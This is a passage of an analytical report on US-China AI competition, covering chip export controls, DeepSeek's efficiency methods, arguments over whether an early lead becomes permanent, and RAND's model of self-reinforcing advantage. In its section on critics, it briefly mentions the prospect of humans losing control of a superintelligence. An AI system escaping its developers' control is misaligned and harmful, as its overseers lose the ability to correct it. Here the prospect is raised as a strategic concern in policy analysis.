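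The same month, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, and Ahmed reported that Z.ai had delayed releases after losing rented chips. ChinaTalk calculates that for every 10% of rented compute the rule blocks, China's supply of frontier compute would be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half would therefore delay it by nearly six months, though the delay in model ability would be shorter. The effect depends heavily on enforcement, and the rule has gaps. It exempts systems that only recommend content, which is the main business of ByteDance, probably the largest tenant in Johor, and it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. Smuggling is also a problem, and American officials are investigating one company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

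China is only about six months behind the US in AI, although 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much compute. Each step in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so even a large advantage gives only a modest lead. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that the US would be 13 months ahead without fast following, in which Chinese developers learn from the leader. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months to the lead. That is plausible only if more chips and better algorithms together multiply the leader's effective compute about 13-fold a year. Fast following would then reduce the lag to six or seven months.

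The shortage also limits the research Chinese companies can do. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving existing customers took most of the company's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

### Inventions born of scarcity

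DeepSeek became famous for training its V3 model at a cost of about $6 million. The figure comes from multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run and leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. Even so, V3 was cheap for its performance. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours, 11 times as many, to train its largest Llama 3 model, which performed at a similar level.

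Several techniques made this possible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word, because it sends different inputs to different specialised sections of the model. DeepSeek improved this existing approach by finding better ways to divide the work. Its chips were a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, and they exchanged data slowly. DeepSeek's engineers therefore reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this exchange.

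DeepSeek's work on attention is more original. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones to decide which are relevant. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model with sparse attention, which first makes a quick, rough selection and then compares each token with only about 2,000 others, reducing the total to about 200 million. The selection takes some computation, so the real saving is smaller, but DeepSeek was able to cut its prices by more than half. An earlier DeepSeek invention, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data the model has to store about the text so far. AI Under Heaven argues that Chinese developers lead the world in this kind of efficiency research.

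Moonshot's contribution shows how hard it can be to separate copying from invention. In 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan published Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters, and tested it on small models. Moonshot worked out how to use it on large models and reported that it halved the compute needed for the same result.

These are real contributions to the field, but Chinese developers published most of them, so American companies can use the same methods on far more chips. AI Under Heaven also argues that even the most innovative Chinese developers mostly use their discoveries to build products that imitate American ones. Chinese developers often lead in efficiency, but American companies have usually decided what everyone is trying to build.

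### Which premises hold for algorithms and which for chips

Most of the catch-up argument is sound for algorithms. A follower can observe the leader's results and copy them, sometimes from little more than a hint, and copying takes fewer resources than discovering. The premise that there is a single path is about half right, since Chinese developers pursue the same abilities but have found their own ways to reach them. The premise that engineers and state money can substitute for originality looks wrong, because small, privately funded teams with original ideas did much of the catching up.

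Chips are much harder to copy. Huawei can buy Nvidia's chips and take them apart, but it can't make the equivalent without machines and memory that other countries refuse to sell. Engineers and state money matter much more here, and they have built a real industry, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei is also trying its own approach. It already links 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and plans to stack layers of processors to fit in more transistors. But its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's in 2028.

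*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) similarly rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, and at parity with China in models. Parity overstates China's position, given its lag in models, but the paper is right that China is much further behind in chips. China's models depend partly on chips that it cannot make, so its success in algorithms is less secure than it looks. A country that is years behind in chips can stay months behind in models only while it can rent or smuggle the leader's chips, learn from the leader's models, or keep making efficiency gains of its own. In late 2026, American companies and officials made it considerably harder for China to get American chips or learn from American models.

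## Can an early lead in AI become permanent?

A lead in AI could become permanent in two ways. The leader could use it to disable its rivals before they catch up, or the lead could make the leader improve faster than its rivals, so that the gap keeps growing. AI is already speeding up AI research, which makes a growing gap more plausible than it was a few years ago. But the lag between the United States and China has shown no clear trend since 2025, and the most detailed model of how a lead could grow this way depends heavily on numbers nobody knows.

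### The case for arriving first

In September 2026 Donald Trump opposed calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a more careful version of this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for "complete world domination".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who expect an early lead in AI to become permanent. They expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research, so progress no longer has to wait for human researchers and any gap between the leader and the others widens. In their account, the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that older armed forces cannot match. Finally, it stops all other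 AI programmes by force or threat, after which nobody can challenge it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a well-known version of the military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligent systems could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be equally decisive.

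If military technology advances ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace, but a lead of six months, about what the United States has now, would equal only five years. Aschenbrenner argues, however, that if AI improves itself very quickly, even a few months could separate systems at roughly human level from systems far above it.

Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, conclude that democracies must develop powerful AI first. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that powerful AI could remove that need. Aschenbrenner adds that robotic soldiers and police would never join a coup, so a dictator who controlled them might never lose power. He says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values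 are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

Amodei has written that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" and hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies stay on top (quoted in Amadori et al.). In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he said China was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that the "critical period" for building extremely capable AI would probably fall within those years. On this view, democracies need to keep their lead only until such AI arrives.

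Anthropic wants that lead to be 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that a lead could last because a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements to its algorithms. As the company's models take over more of the research, they help build better models, which makes each chip more valuable.

Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist, and Chinese developers are still only about six months behind. The prediction could yet come true, since it was about later generations of models, but no company has built such a lead as soon as the prediction implied.

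### What Arbel and Tokson dispute

Arbel and Tokson reject most of this case. They argue that AI development has no natural end, unlike the space race, which ended when an astronaut planted a flag on the Moon. In their view, the leader could win for good only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring it permanently, or by threatening it with annihilation. They say anyone who wants that should admit it.

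The lack of a finish line is a good objection to the language of victory, but it does not necessarily undermine the case for seeking a lead, because a leader's advantage can keep growing even if the contest never ends. Anthropic also thinks the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, yet it still wants a durable lead in what it calls an ongoing contest.

The spread of knowledge is a bigger problem for the argument that an early lead can become permanent. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI overtook Google by using the transformer, which Google itself had published. Spies could steal what companies do not publish. AI models sit in the networked data centres of private firms, which are easier targets than classified government facilities.

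Aschenbrenner agrees about the leaks. He wrote in Situational Awareness that someone could pass on the key recipe for a model in a one-hour phone call, and that China could also steal the finished model. If that model could do AI research, China would have its own self-improving AI. He therefore wants the companies to tighten their security drastically, while Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead helps the follower. They disagree about how much of the leaking anyone can prevent. Anthropic's success in reducing distillation suggests that companies can prevent some of it, but it doesn't show whether they can keep out a determined state.

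Arbel and Tokson also think AI companies have few network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Customers switch between models according to price and convenience, and a Google engineer once wrote an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Arbel and Tokson concede there are strong arguments on both sides. Weak network effects would make it hard to keep customers, but a lead could still grow because a company or country can spend its AI income on more chips and learn from how people use its models.

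Their last major objection is that AI-directed hacking could not easily disable China's nuclear weapons, because many of its nuclear systems are not connected to networks. But not all of Aschenbrenner's scenarios depend on hacking. In Situational Awareness he imagines sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage them, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Designing, building and deploying all of this would take time, during which the rival would still have its weapons and a growing reason to use them. Arbel and Tokson warn of a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous" in the early stages.

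The belief that an early lead can become permanent can be dangerous even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race driven by this belief poses serious security risks for the United States. They propose making the US AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

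Other critics question whether the leader would stay in control of its AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Amadori and colleagues identify the same assumption at the centre of the case for building such AI first. Many people who expect equally rapid progress think humans would lose control of a superintelligence, in which case it would hardly matter who built it.

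### What happens when AI speeds up AI research

Arbel and Tokson accept that recursive self-improvement could in principle produce a durable lead, but they doubt that it will. They point out that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will probably become the main limits. China may have the advantage in these areas. They also argue that competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves.

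Their article appeared in May 2026, and later events have made their doubts less convincing. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, one of his main reasons for wanting to slow down is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which he sees as the beginnings of recursive self-improvement.

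The electricity argument is also weaker than it looks. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that China took about a decade to add as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has. This is far more plausible than Arbel and Tokson's claim that China added more than that in 2024 alone. In any case, China is short of chips rather than power, so a hardware limit would currently help the United States keep its lead.

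The argument that competitors will soon begin improving themselves too is stronger, as an example shows. The researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that better software has recently doubled what a given amount of compute can do about every six months. Suppose the follower is six months behind, or one doubling. The leader then automates its research and progresses four times as fast, doubling every six weeks. Over the next six months the leader gains four doublings and the follower gains one. The gap grows from one doubling to four, so the leader's advantage rises from twofold to sixteenfold.

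If the follower now automates its own research, both advance at the new pace. The leader stays sixteen times ahead, but the follower still matches each advance six months later. A single acceleration therefore makes a six-month lead much more valuable without making it any longer. During those six months, a sixteenfold advantage might be enough for the leader to do something irreversible. The follower would fall further behind in time only if the leader's advantage kept speeding up the leader's own research.

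So far, leaders and followers appear to be speeding up together. Progress at the frontier has accelerated since 2024, while the lag in months has stayed roughly the same. However, a change inside the companies might not be visible in their public models.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the conditions under which a lead grows. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a human can. A decisive economic advantage is an early lead that reinforces itself, so that the follower can no longer catch up. The advantage depends on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, not on any particular level of ability. Having it does not mean the leader can force other countries to obey.

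The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- x, the technology gap, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- z, the deployment gap, is how much more the leader uses AI in its economy.
- h, the hardware gap, is how much more computing infrastructure the leader has.

All three are on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a gap squares the leader's advantage. For example, a threefold advantage becomes ninefold. The gap in income, y, depends on the other gaps, and if investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, y = x + z. The gaps change at these rates:

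dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)⁺

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start in each area, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. If λx is negative, copying closes the technology gap, and if it is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap. Using AI more widely teaches its developers how to improve it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage holds back deployment with strength τ. The ⁺ sets this term to zero when there is no shortage. During a shortage, the first equation also uses h in place of z, because developers can't learn from AI they lack the chips to run. μ is how strongly higher income increases spending on hardware.

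Without the β term, the first equation is the catch-up equation, where φ is the difference between the two sides' own rates of innovation and −λx is the strength of copying. But Sytsma assumes that the leader's extra innovation fades, so any gap that isn't self-reinforcing eventually closes instead of settling above zero. The model's long-run outcomes therefore don't include the steady lag that measurements of Chinese and American AI models suggest.

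Suppose that the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of x pushes the deployment gap up until the push, ρ·x, equals the rate at which the follower closes it. This happens when z = ρ·x/|λz|. What the leader learns from that extra use widens the technology gap at a rate of β·ρ·x/|λz|, while copying narrows it at a rate of |λx|·x. If both λx and λz are negative, the lead therefore feeds on itself when:

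βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. It does not require recursive self-improvement, because the technology gap would close on its own. If λx is positive, the lead always reinforces itself. The table applies the test to the four cases in the RAND report.

| Case | λx | λz | β | ρ | βρ | λxλz | With plentiful hardware, the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Fades |
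| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Grows |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 | Grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Grows |

In the development flywheel scenario, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is about twenty times the threshold of 0.04, so the lead grows easily even though the follower copies quickly. In the scaling wall scenario, where AI progress runs into limits, 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is far below the threshold of 0.0625, so the two blocs return to equality.

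The "stable gap" passes the test for growth, yet Sytsma describes it as bounded. The reason is that hardware is scarce in that case, which changes the test. A lead can then grow only if the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and so earns still more. The condition becomes:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the stable gap, μ is 0.05 and λh is −0.15, so the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015. The lead fades, but on these numbers the gap takes about 30 years to halve, which is close enough to permanent for most purposes. In the development flywheel, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, and the lead still grows. The hardware shortage slows that growth, so the technology gap would double in about four and a half years instead of about one.

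A chip shortage can help the follower by slowing the leader down, but it can also protect a leader that can afford more chips than the follower, an effect Sytsma calls a hardware moat. The United States currently has far more chips than China and far more private money to buy them.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs covered 20 years, head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and both fast and slow investment.

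In about 21 percent of the runs, the lead faded. In another 28 percent it grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51 percent, the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's. If the two sides start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years to reach that ratio.

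The lead faded in 20 to 24 percent of runs, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mattered mainly when the lead was already self-reinforcing. With fast investment, a hundredfold gap appeared in 46 percent of runs after a three-month head start and in 62 percent after a two-year one. This may be the most useful result in the report for deciding whether to race. Two extra years do not make a fading lead permanent, though even a three-month head start can be enough if leads are self-reinforcing.

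Of the 2,024 runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx, meaning that the technology improved itself. Of the other 82, the hardware moat produced 80 and the development flywheel two. Sytsma explains that the flywheel is rare partly because the leader usually runs short of hardware as it uses more AI, and the hardware moat then takes over.

These shares are not probabilities, because the range chosen for λx determined most of the outcomes. The simulations drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every positive value makes the lead grow. Since 62.5 percent of that range is positive, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx. Of those, 78 percent reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the others. The table uses those two rates to estimate the results for readers who think self-improving technology is more or less likely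 than the range implies.

| Chance that λx is positive | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | Share of those gaps with self-improving technology |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 13 percent | 61 percent |
| 62.5 percent (RAND's range) | 51 percent | 96 percent |
| 90 percent | 70 percent | 99 percent |

The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time, which equals growth of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. Automated research might make this growth four times as fast, adding 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumed that half of this added progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader instead of leaking to the follower. This gives 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53.

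Arbel and Tokson are essentially arguing about that last quarter. If only an eighth of the gain stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.26, and λx would be positive in fewer than half of the draws. The calculation also mixes two effects. Automated research adds a fixed amount to the leader's growth, as in the example of the four doublings, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when x = 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. A fixed addition would widen the gap, but with copying the gap would level off.

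### Could the follower still stop it?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own before trying to stop the leader. The stronger of two strategies, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced compute and limits how quickly it can turn income into infrastructure. The other, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that the strongest version of each strategy prevented within 20 years.

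| Strategy | Self-improving technology | No self-improving technology |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Ecosystem containment | 1 percent | 19 percent |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap from self-improving technology, it delayed the gap by only about 1.3 years on average. Earlier denial worked better but still prevented only about a quarter of these gaps. Sytsma's plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that self-improving technology took a median of about 10 years to produce a hundredfold gap, and only three in some runs. The other routes took about 14.5 years. Sytsma concludes that a weak early response works better than a strong late one.

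The 12 percent figure depends on how strongly the follower can respond in the model. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so the technology keeps improving itself in any run where λx started above 0.06. A follower that could interfere more with the leader's research would do better, though it might have to use sabotage or force.

These results do not show whether American export controls work, because the simulations model a follower trying to hold back the leader, and export controls do the opposite. The leader in the model also need not be the United States. The summary in *Decisive Economic Advantage* suggests that China could gain an advantage without having the best models, because it is good at building infrastructure and using technology on a large scale.

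### What the model assumes

Many of Sytsma's assumptions make the calculations possible at the cost of realism, and some make runaway leads more likely.

The model treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people to work with AI never makes additional AI less productive. Sytsma also derives a version in which people remain necessary. In that version, extra AI adds less to income while there is still little of it. This weakens every feedback loop that runs through deployment, but a lead can still reinforce itself.

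The model also treats the strength of copying as constant. In reality, a follower may copy faster when it is far behind, because it has more to gain. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that this would make runaway leads less common and turn unlimited gaps into very large but finite ones. Other research on catching up suggests that copying can also weaken when the gap is very large, which would make permanent leads more likely. It is therefore hard to say which way this assumption biases the results.

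Everything in the model happens smoothly and predictably, so a follower cannot overtake the leader through a lucky discovery that opens a new path. The two blocs do not trade goods with each other, there are no other countries to ally with, and neither bloc changes how much it saves. All hardware, from chips to power stations, is a single quantity.

The model also assumes that AGI does what its operators want, with no misuse or loss of control, so it leaves out the possibility that rushing to build a lead causes an accident that destroys that lead. It measures income, not military power, so a hundredfold gap would show that the leader could afford a much larger army, but not that it could disarm a country with nuclear weapons. The opening pages of Sytsma's report describe falling behind as "essentially permanent" once the lead reinforces itself, but its conclusion says that conditions can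 change and that rivals can, in principle, still contest the advantage.

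## Are the United States and China running the same race?

Measuring a lag, or asking whether a lead could become permanent, makes sense only if both countries are pursuing the same goal. The first premise of the catch-up argument, that progress in AI follows one path, also depends on this. The evidence suggests that their goals partly overlap. Leading companies in both countries say they want artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Chinese government is interested in AGI, but it has put far more effort into getting factories, hospitals and shops to use existing AI.

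### What each country is aiming for

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which describes the American data-centre boom as a risky bet on AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) attributes the bet to a belief that the first nation to reach superintelligence "wins everything".

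China's main AI programme is AI Plus. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's executive branch, told every ministry and province to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. The programme's numerical targets are for how widely AI is used. New smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, should reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. This is a looser target than integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, which is how VandeHei describes it. The State Council's list of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars and wearables, so China could get a long way towards 90 percent as people replace their old ones.

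The programme is meant to address domestic problems. According to VandeHei, China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment is about 19 percent, and consumers spend too little to buy everything its factories make. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, proposes robots for dangerous jobs and for industries short of workers, and AI-assisted diagnosis in local clinics (English translation by Euclera). Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025).

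Public money follows the same pattern. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, spread across chips, data, robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. That averages $28 billion a year, about 4 percent of what the four American companies plan to spend this year. Funds guided by the Chinese state put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. American private investors put in more than that in 2025 alone.

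But spending is weak evidence of intentions, because a country that can't get enough chips can't spend $650 billion on data centres even if it wants to. Beijing's response when it could get chips is better evidence. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect the domestic chip industry, according to Brookings. By spring 2026 Nvidia had apparently sold none, based on remarks by the US commerce secretary cited by Asia Society. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first to build it would win permanently, would probably have let its companies buy every chip available. Beijing instead accepted slower progress in exchange for less dependence on America, which makes sense if it expects the contest to last for decades.

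Many accounts also exaggerate the contrast between the two countries by comparing American companies with the Chinese government. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, point out in The Wire China that the Trump administration seems more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor and cares more about spreading American technology abroad. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that America would be winning if 80 percent of the world used its technology, which is a target for adoption much like Beijing's.

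### China's pursuit of general intelligence

Chinese company founders talk about AGI much as American ones do. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 article staged as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, collects their statements. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said, "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made a commercial case, arguing that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

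Founders have an interest in sounding ambitious to investors, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said at the time that nobody yet knew how to build AGI. But companies have since put money into pursuing it. DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of all its departments, and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, plans to spend the proceeds of a stock market listing on AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Tencent's Yao Shunyu told an event attended by senior Beijing officials that he wants to set up a long-term organisation in China to pursue AGI, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*.

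It is harder to tell what the government wants, partly because the phrase it uses, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI". In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A couple of months later the party's newspaper explained the phrase as AI that can do several tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. The industry ministry then included it in a funding round that asked for data centres with only 1,024 chips. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, but warned that this could change.

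The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the phrase again, in a promise to keep "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that the modest reading no longer works, because the same passage discusses general-purpose models separately. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) says, more cautiously, that the phrase need not mean what "AGI" means in English. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reads "exploring" as a hedge by officials who aren't convinced that ever larger models are the only route.

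Qian seems right that the plan means AGI, but the more cautious readers seem right that AGI is not a high priority in it. The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its scientific projects and proposes feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, so the reference to AGI is not isolated. But the plan gives AGI no deadline or budget and leaves it out of the executive summary. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AGI seriously without being convinced that it is near or all-important.

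Chinese researchers also tend to imagine a different route to AGI. In the leading American companies, the main theory is recursive self-improvement, starting with AI that writes code. Many Chinese scientists think intelligence needs contact with the physical world, and they describe a loop with three parts:

1. A model takes in images and other inputs as well as text.
2. A "world model" predicts what will happen if the system acts in a certain way.
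3. A robot or other machine carries out the action, and the result becomes new training data.

This loop would be slow, because robots can't practise as fast as software. It would also suit China, which has many factories but few advanced chips, and which installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Qian suspects that the shortage of compute is one reason the theory is popular. If the theory is right, China could create its own technological path, as South Korea's mobile phone makers did, and tests of coding and mathematics wouldn't measure much of its progress.

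Chinese companies may be less committed to this route than their public statements suggest. MiniMax, which Chinese competitors see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, though most technical readers would. Automating research is useful whatever a company thinks about AGI, so how often Chinese policy documents mention "AGI" is a poor measure of what Chinese developers are doing.

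### Did the race begin as a fiction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). In the strong version of the story, the two countries are racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that this version was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). On this account, the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States, which use China as a justification.

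The thesis makes several claims, and they don't all hold up equally well.

Talk of an AI race comes from China as well as the West. American fears grew out of a real Chinese plan in 2017, according to Transformer, although Beijing was then mostly interested in facial recognition, self-driving vehicles and industrial automation. Kai-Fu Lee, who made a career in Beijing, did as much as anyone to popularise the idea of a race in 2018. China's state news agency celebrated DeepSeek's R1 as putting the country in front. In September 2026 China's state security minister described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Xiao, a Tsinghua University scholar who argues against the framing in *Beyond the AI Race*, also treats it as now shaping opinion in both countries.

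The claim is much more convincing against the strong version of the story, in which the winner rules permanently. None of these Chinese statements mentions such a winner. VandeHei writes that both countries agree whoever has the most powerful AI "holds power", but cites no Chinese official for this.

**China's government isn't racing to AGI, but several of its companies are.** Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, and reported that most influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached the opposite conclusion in a study of AI in Wuhan. It took DeepSeek's success as confirmation that the two countries are racing to AGI, which it called a goal of both China's national government and its companies. The 2026 plan supports CSET about the goal, but the goal has no deadline, budget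 or central project, so the government is hardly racing towards it. Several Chinese companies, however, are plainly trying to build AGI as fast as their chips allow.

The race is still mostly among American companies, because a Chinese developer six months behind the frontier is a more distant rival to OpenAI than Anthropic or Google is. But Kimi K3 came third on a major index only weeks after the models ahead of it appeared, so American companies now have to watch Chinese ones too.

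Even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out. The timing is consistent with this, since the Politburo first stressed general AI in spring 2023, a few months after the American chip controls. But ChatGPT came out weeks after the controls, and it would probably have led Beijing to pay more attention to general AI even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race.

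### Several races at once

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND accept that the United States is competing with China but deny that AGI is the only prize. They describe five contests, and think America has a narrow lead in the first and a precarious position in the rest.

| Contest | America's problem | What its government should do |
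|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Chinese models are only months behind, and spies target American laboratories | Supply compute, energy and talent, enforce export controls and improve security |
| National security | Slow purchasing and late access to the newest models | Develop military and defensive uses together with AI companies |
| Economic use | Weak manufacturing and fear of unemployment | Subsidise AI in industry and retrain workers |
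| Global technology stack | Investors prefer rich countries to developing ones | Help to finance digital infrastructure in developing countries |
| Race to the bottom on safety | Both countries are tempted to cut corners | Rehearse for disasters and cooperate narrowly with China |

In Kahl and Mitre's model, a country could have the best AI and still lose the wider competition. This explains much better than the idea of a single race why China can trail in AI models and lead in robots. The model's weakness is that it offers no way to rank the contests when they conflict. Strict export controls protect America's position in innovation but make it harder to get the world to use American chips and data centres. Moving faster on innovation also worsens the race to the bottom.

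Kahl has since gone further. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), subtitled "Neither America Nor China Can Achieve True Tech Dominance", criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. It predicts that both countries will remain powerful. A self-reinforcing lead of the kind RAND modelled would refute that prediction.

Brookings sees China competing on three other measures: efficiency, adoption and physical integration, which means putting AI into cars, phones and robots. Quantisation, for example, improves efficiency by storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Alibaba can use it to halve the memory its models need with little loss of quality, and Moonshot has built it into training. Efficiency also helps adoption, because a model that needs less memory can run on cheaper chips, perhaps even on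 a phone.

Brookings itself gives the best reason to doubt that China is running a separate race. It attributes China's approach partly to necessity, because Chinese companies can't match American ones on compute. If that is the main reason, the companies would join the American race as soon as they had the chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that government policy is more than a reaction to scarcity, but they don't show what the companies would choose.

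### Is spreading AI through the economy the real contest?

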